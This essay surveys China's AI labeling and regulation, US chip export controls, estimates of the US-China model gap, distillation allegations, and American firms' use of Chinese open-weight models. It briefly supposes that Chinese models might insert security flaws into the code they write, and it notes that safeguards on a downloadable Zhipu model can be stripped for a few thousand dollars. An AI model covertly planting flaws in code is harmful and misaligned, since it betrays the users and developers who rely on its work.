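China's labeling system works much less well in practice than on paper. The newsletter ocpl, in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, found plenty of unlabeled AI videos on major platforms after the system had been in place for nearly ten months. Taking a screenshot of an image removes its hidden mark. Commercial detectors recognized 91 percent of fully AI-made images but only 55 percent of real images that AI had partly altered. Platforms also wrongly flag human work, and some artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs.

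Companies have a commercial incentive to let users avoid visible labels. Dreamina, an image and video service owned by ByteDance, puts visible watermarks on free users' content but lets paying customers avoid them. The rules permit this if the provider keeps records and leaves the hidden mark in place. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC nevertheless penalized Dreamina's Chinese version, Jimeng AI, and other apps for labeling violations in 2026.

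The CAC has relied on campaigns to make up the difference. By September 2026, one against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). That total is small compared with the more than 130 million videos that Chinese users upload each day, by ocpl's figure. The examples that the CAC published were mostly impersonation of public figures and sexual material harmful to minors. Action against these is largely uncontroversial, but the CAC chose which cases to publicize, so they are little evidence of how much political speech it removed.

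### Newer rules and the missing AI law

Several newer rules address social harms more directly. Since July 2026, providers of AI companions have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine and guard against emotional dependence, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Since March, organizations have had to put AI projects through an ethics review, with outside experts for some high-risk systems. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* that the Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September on liability for deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbots' false answers.

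These give some support to the account of Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar whom Sheehan counted among the notable voices in China's AI debate. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) argued that regulators step in when a technology starts to cause concrete social problems. She was writing in a state newspaper and had little reason to dwell on censorship, but a rule about emotional dependence on chatbots is hard to explain by censorship alone.

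In 2023, after the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law, Sheehan expected China to adopt a comprehensive one in the years ahead. The legislature included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but by mid-2026 it had published no official draft. Regulators have instead kept adding narrow rules, which are quicker to write and easier to correct.

### Whether the rules have slowed Chinese companies

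Neither the January 2022 post nor the April 2023 digest discussed whether regulation would hold Chinese companies back. MERICS expected regulation to do little damage, but a year later Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) took the opposite view. At the end of 2025, the authorities were still trying to balance control of chatbots with innovation, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

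The rules did not stop DeepSeek from succeeding, but registration, testing and filtering all take staff and time, which is a bigger burden for a small company than for Alibaba. Because the Interim Measures exempt research, most of this work comes when a company launches a product rather than when it trains a model. The rules are therefore more likely to have delayed the public release of Chinese chatbots than to have made the underlying models much weaker. Comparing how long Chinese companies take to release the same model at home and abroad would be a good test of this.

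## How strong Chinese AI is and what holds it back

Content rules take up Chinese companies' staff and time, but CFR's fellows have focused far more on the shortage of advanced chips. They agree that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, but differ on how much that gap matters. Some doubt that US export controls do more good than harm.

### Segal on DeepSeek in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems, and a free chatbot app. R1 rivaled American models and seemed to have cost very little. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, briefly lost about $600 billion in market value. Segal said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that February that the release had cast doubt on three assumptions: that competitive AI needs vast spending and computing power, that the United States was far ahead, and that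 Washington had effective tools for slowing China.

Even so, Segal thought it was a bit of an exaggeration to call DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment". The widely quoted cost of $6 million covered only the last stage of training, and some analysts believed DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, far more than people had first assumed. DeepSeek had found a way to get by with fewer chips, but its chief executive still said that chips were the company's biggest constraint. Segal also disliked the comparison with a space race because he did not think AI had a finish line.

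Segal borrowed another argument from Jeff Ding, a professor at George Washington University, who thinks people pay too much attention to AI breakthroughs and too little to diffusion. Like Laskai in 2017, Segal compared AI to electricity, which changed war through its many ordinary uses rather than through "electric ray guns". A country needs chips both to train AI and to run it throughout its economy, so a shortage could hold China back even if the country still produced an occasional brilliant model.

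Segal conceded that the controls were also making China more innovative. Chinese professors used to look down on working with private companies but were now under heavy pressure to support them, and state laboratories were building similar links. He gave no figures, so this change is hard to weigh against the chip shortage. He still expected the United States to stay at the cutting edge for five to ten years.

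Other fellows were more worried about the side effects of the controls. In CFR's *DeepSeek* (2025), a round-up from January 31, Sebastian Elbaum, CFR's technologist in residence, said limited hardware had probably led DeepSeek's engineers to some of their best ideas, such as programming their chips at a very low level to get around limits on how fast the chips could move data. Duffy warned that the more Washington constrained Chinese developers, the more it risked making China the leader in cheap, energy-saving AI, which most countries would find more useful than ever-larger models. But Rush Doshi, who directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative, thought it premature to weaken the controls, since DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from loopholes that Washington could close.

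### The disagreement over DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, on April 24, 2026. Three fellows from outside Segal's program assessed it in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

McGuire thought V4 showed that the American lead was holding and the controls were working. DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the best models. McGuire considered this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month lead, which he thought might be growing because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research. DeepSeek also admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro, the larger version, to most customers. McGuire praised some of the engineering but noted that American companies were making similar gains in efficiency. He expected the American lead to grow to years if Washington closed the remaining loopholes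 in the controls.

Horowitz agreed that American models were better but thought adoption was the more important contest. V4 was an open-weight model, and he put its price at no more than a quarter of what American competitors charged. Many countries, especially poorer ones, would be happy with a model that was good enough. He pointed out that Chinese models already had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Downloads are a rough measure of adoption, though, since a developer can download a model and never use it again.

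Brandt also put the lead at about seven months. She was most concerned about distillation and proposed financial sanctions on companies that distilled American models without permission. She also suggested persuading other governments to treat the practice as industrial espionage, and adding the companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations subject to trade restrictions.

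All three relied partly on allegations. US officials have alleged that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Horowitz thought this likely. McGuire found it notable that DeepSeek's paper did not name the chips, but a company could have other reasons for omitting them. The White House, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have accused Chinese actors of large-scale distillation. Horowitz attributed more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, but Anthropic had given those figures in February 2026 as combined totals for three Chinese companies, and had attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek.

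Segal was less concerned about distillation in 2025. He said that OpenAI's terms of use forbade it but that it seemed fairly common in the field. McGuire has since distinguished more sharply between kinds of distillation, saying that the leading American companies distill their own large models into smaller ones but don't distill one another's.

These fellows disagree about what decides the competition, the gap between the best models or how widely people use the models. They also disagree about whether export controls slow China more than they spur it to innovate.

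### How far behind Chinese models are

The seven-month figure probably comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many test results into one index of capability. It is an average since 2023, over which time the gap ranged from four to fourteen months, so it doesn't measure the gap when V4 came out. DeepSeek compared V4 with several models, including GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about four and a half months earlier. Epoch AI separately found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

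Estimates from later in the year are similar. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said was comparable to the best American models. McGuire told Froman in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that a joint US-British government assessment put the model about six months behind in cyber capabilities. He estimated that China was six to eight months behind overall. He had earlier suggested that the gap was widening, but now said that China was "not falling further behind". He predicted, though, that the American lead would grow within a year.

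*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance difference between Chinese and US AI had fallen to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Converting this figure into months behind requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and a small difference in scores may hide a large one on hard tasks.

Even estimates of the American lead in months depend on the method, because new models appear at irregular intervals and rarely get identical scores. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that an analyst can match a Chinese model with the American one just above it or just below it, or fit a smooth trend to each country's results, and that these methods give different answers. Comparisons of public models also miss the strongest American systems, which their developers have kept private,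 so the real lead is probably somewhat longer than these comparisons suggest.

In a November report, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that the assumed six-month American lead no longer held in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was five months older, so the example shortens the supposed lead by only one month.

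The chairs' more serious concern is safety. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A five-month lead gives defenders little time to prepare.

### Whether export controls slow China down

The U.S. can restrict chips made abroad because every advanced chip depends on American technology somewhere in its production, McGuire explained in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a CFR podcast from spring 2026. The controls can cover, for example, chips that a Taiwanese company makes with Dutch equipment. The first Trump administration used this power against one company, Huawei, in 2020. The Biden administration extended it in October 2022 to certain chips for all of China.

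McGuire thought the controls would hurt more over time, so a good Chinese model in 2025 did not surprise him. As the best models came to need more computing power, models six months behind them would need more too. Even on generous assumptions, he expected Huawei to make only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's, and its own plans implied that the gap would grow to seventeen times in two years. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

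Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host and a CFR senior fellow, had supported the controls in 2022 but now had doubts. He was surprised to learn that Chinese companies could still legally train their models on American cloud services, and asked whether this loophole was bigger than the part of the policy that Washington enforced. McGuire agreed that it was, given how capable AI had become.

Mallaby also argued that a lead of three to six months mattered less than how fast companies adopt AI. A law firm, for example, needs its clients' consent, security checks and new contracts before it can use AI on their files, and getting these may take longer than China needs to catch up. McGuire replied that no advantage in deployment could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. That may be true, but no estimate of the current lead is anywhere near that long.

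Mallaby also thought the controls had made Washington miss a chance to work with Beijing to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire doubted the chance had ever existed, because Chinese officials see arms control as something the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union. In CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published in September, he still called an agreement "extremely unlikely today".

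The main weakness in McGuire's case is that it is hard to test. He credits the controls with the American lead and blames loopholes for how short it is, so almost any gap would fit his argument. The policy has also kept changing. Duffy reported in October 2023 that Washington was extending the controls to the Nvidia A800 and H800, after chipmakers had released products slightly below the original limits. The Trump administration blocked another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, reversed itself in July and agreed in December to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, according to House Republicans cited in CFR's *The U.S.-China AI Race Is About Much More than Nvidia* (2026).

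Other chips may have reached China through companies that were effectively Chinese. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) described the case of Megaspeed. In October 2023 Washington blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new entity in Singapore, and within four days Megaspeed was a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with only $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought chips worth billions, some of which it allegedly diverted to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he had not known of any diversion at the time.

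### The November 2026 rule and slower Chinese releases

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses several of these problems. According to McGuire, it stops Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips that they are not allowed to buy. It also requires a license to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and restores limits on Chinese shell companies that order chips from manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC.

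Early reports suggest that the rule could hurt Chinese AI developers. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is some of the best recent evidence for McGuire's position, but it is a forecast about a complete cutoff, which Moonshot had not suffered when the article appeared.

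Zhipu's problems initially had a different cause. It missed its planned November release of a model called GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. One of the sources thought the chip rule could now delay the model until 2027.

This supports Brandt's view that distillation matters, but it lends less support to her remedies. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, and it was the American companies' own defenses that slowed it. McGuire doubts that anyone can stop distillation completely. He would rather deny Chinese companies the chips they need for the training that distillation cannot replace.

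There is also new evidence that scarcity encourages invention. On November 23 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If so, this is the sort of efficiency Elbaum described in 2025, although nobody can know whether Zhipu would have found the design without scarcity.

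The controls probably slow Chinese companies more than they help them, at least in the short run. The companies say they want more chips, and even a more efficient design would benefit from having more. Segal's point about universities and state laboratories could still prove right over a decade.

McGuire's larger claim, that tighter controls would produce a lead of years, has not yet been fairly tested. If the new rule stays in force through 2027 and Chinese models are still about six months behind, the claim will look wrong. But the rule may not last that long. Connor Martin, the CFR fellow who wrote the November article on Nvidia, noted that the Commerce Department had publicly distanced itself from the rule and that President Trump had declined to take sides between the officials who disagreed about it.

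### American companies that use Chinese models

The House report is the best support so far for Horowitz's argument, because it shows Chinese models spreading in the United States, which has the best models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The two committees found that companies chose these models for their price, performance and flexibility, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination.

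These cases also show a weakness in McGuire's assessment of V4, in which he wrote that DeepSeek's low price was irrelevant if the company lacked the chips to serve customers. When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, users can run the model on computing they pay for themselves. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, so a shortage of chips in China need not stop Airbnb from using it.

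What China gains is less clear. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Ding uses "diffusion" to mean a country's use of AI in its own economy, and when Airbnb uses a free Chinese model to answer its guests, an American company benefits. Horowitz treats the spread of Chinese models abroad and the use of AI at home as parts of one adoption race, but Chinese models could lead abroad even if China falls behind in using AI itself.

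The committees respond that free models create dependence. Some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. DoorDash estimated that it could need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. That would be costly, but the estimate covered only one model. A company that has already downloaded the weights can also keep using them while it looks for a replacement.

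McGuire wants to go further than the committees, which proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. He told Froman that Washington should stop American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies, stop American cloud providers from hosting their models, and ban anyone from running those models on American chips. His main reason was that Chinese models might insert security flaws into the software they write. These bans would be much less urgent if Chinese models were as hard to deploy as he suggested in April.

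Chinese models may be losing some of their price advantage. Kimi K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, and Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure use), more than some versions of the leading American models cost. If Chinese companies keep building larger models, Horowitz's phrase "cheap and open" may increasingly describe only their older or smaller ones.

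### China's draft export controls

Horowitz's argument also depends on Beijing allowing companies to give their models away. Observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out in August that the releases had continued. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, says the commerce ministry's reported talks with Chinese companies that summer covered closed models as well as open ones.

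The ministry published a draft on October 16. It covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would face controls on deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

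Vivek Chilukuri, of the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's embrace of open-weight models. The exemption covers models that companies have already released, including Airbnb's copies of Qwen. It would not cover a future model before its first release, because that model would not yet be public, and even simplified licensing would let officials refuse or delay the release. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Restricting the models themselves while allowing access through apps fits that aim, since a provider can cut off a user who plans an attack, but it would protect Chinese know-how equally well.
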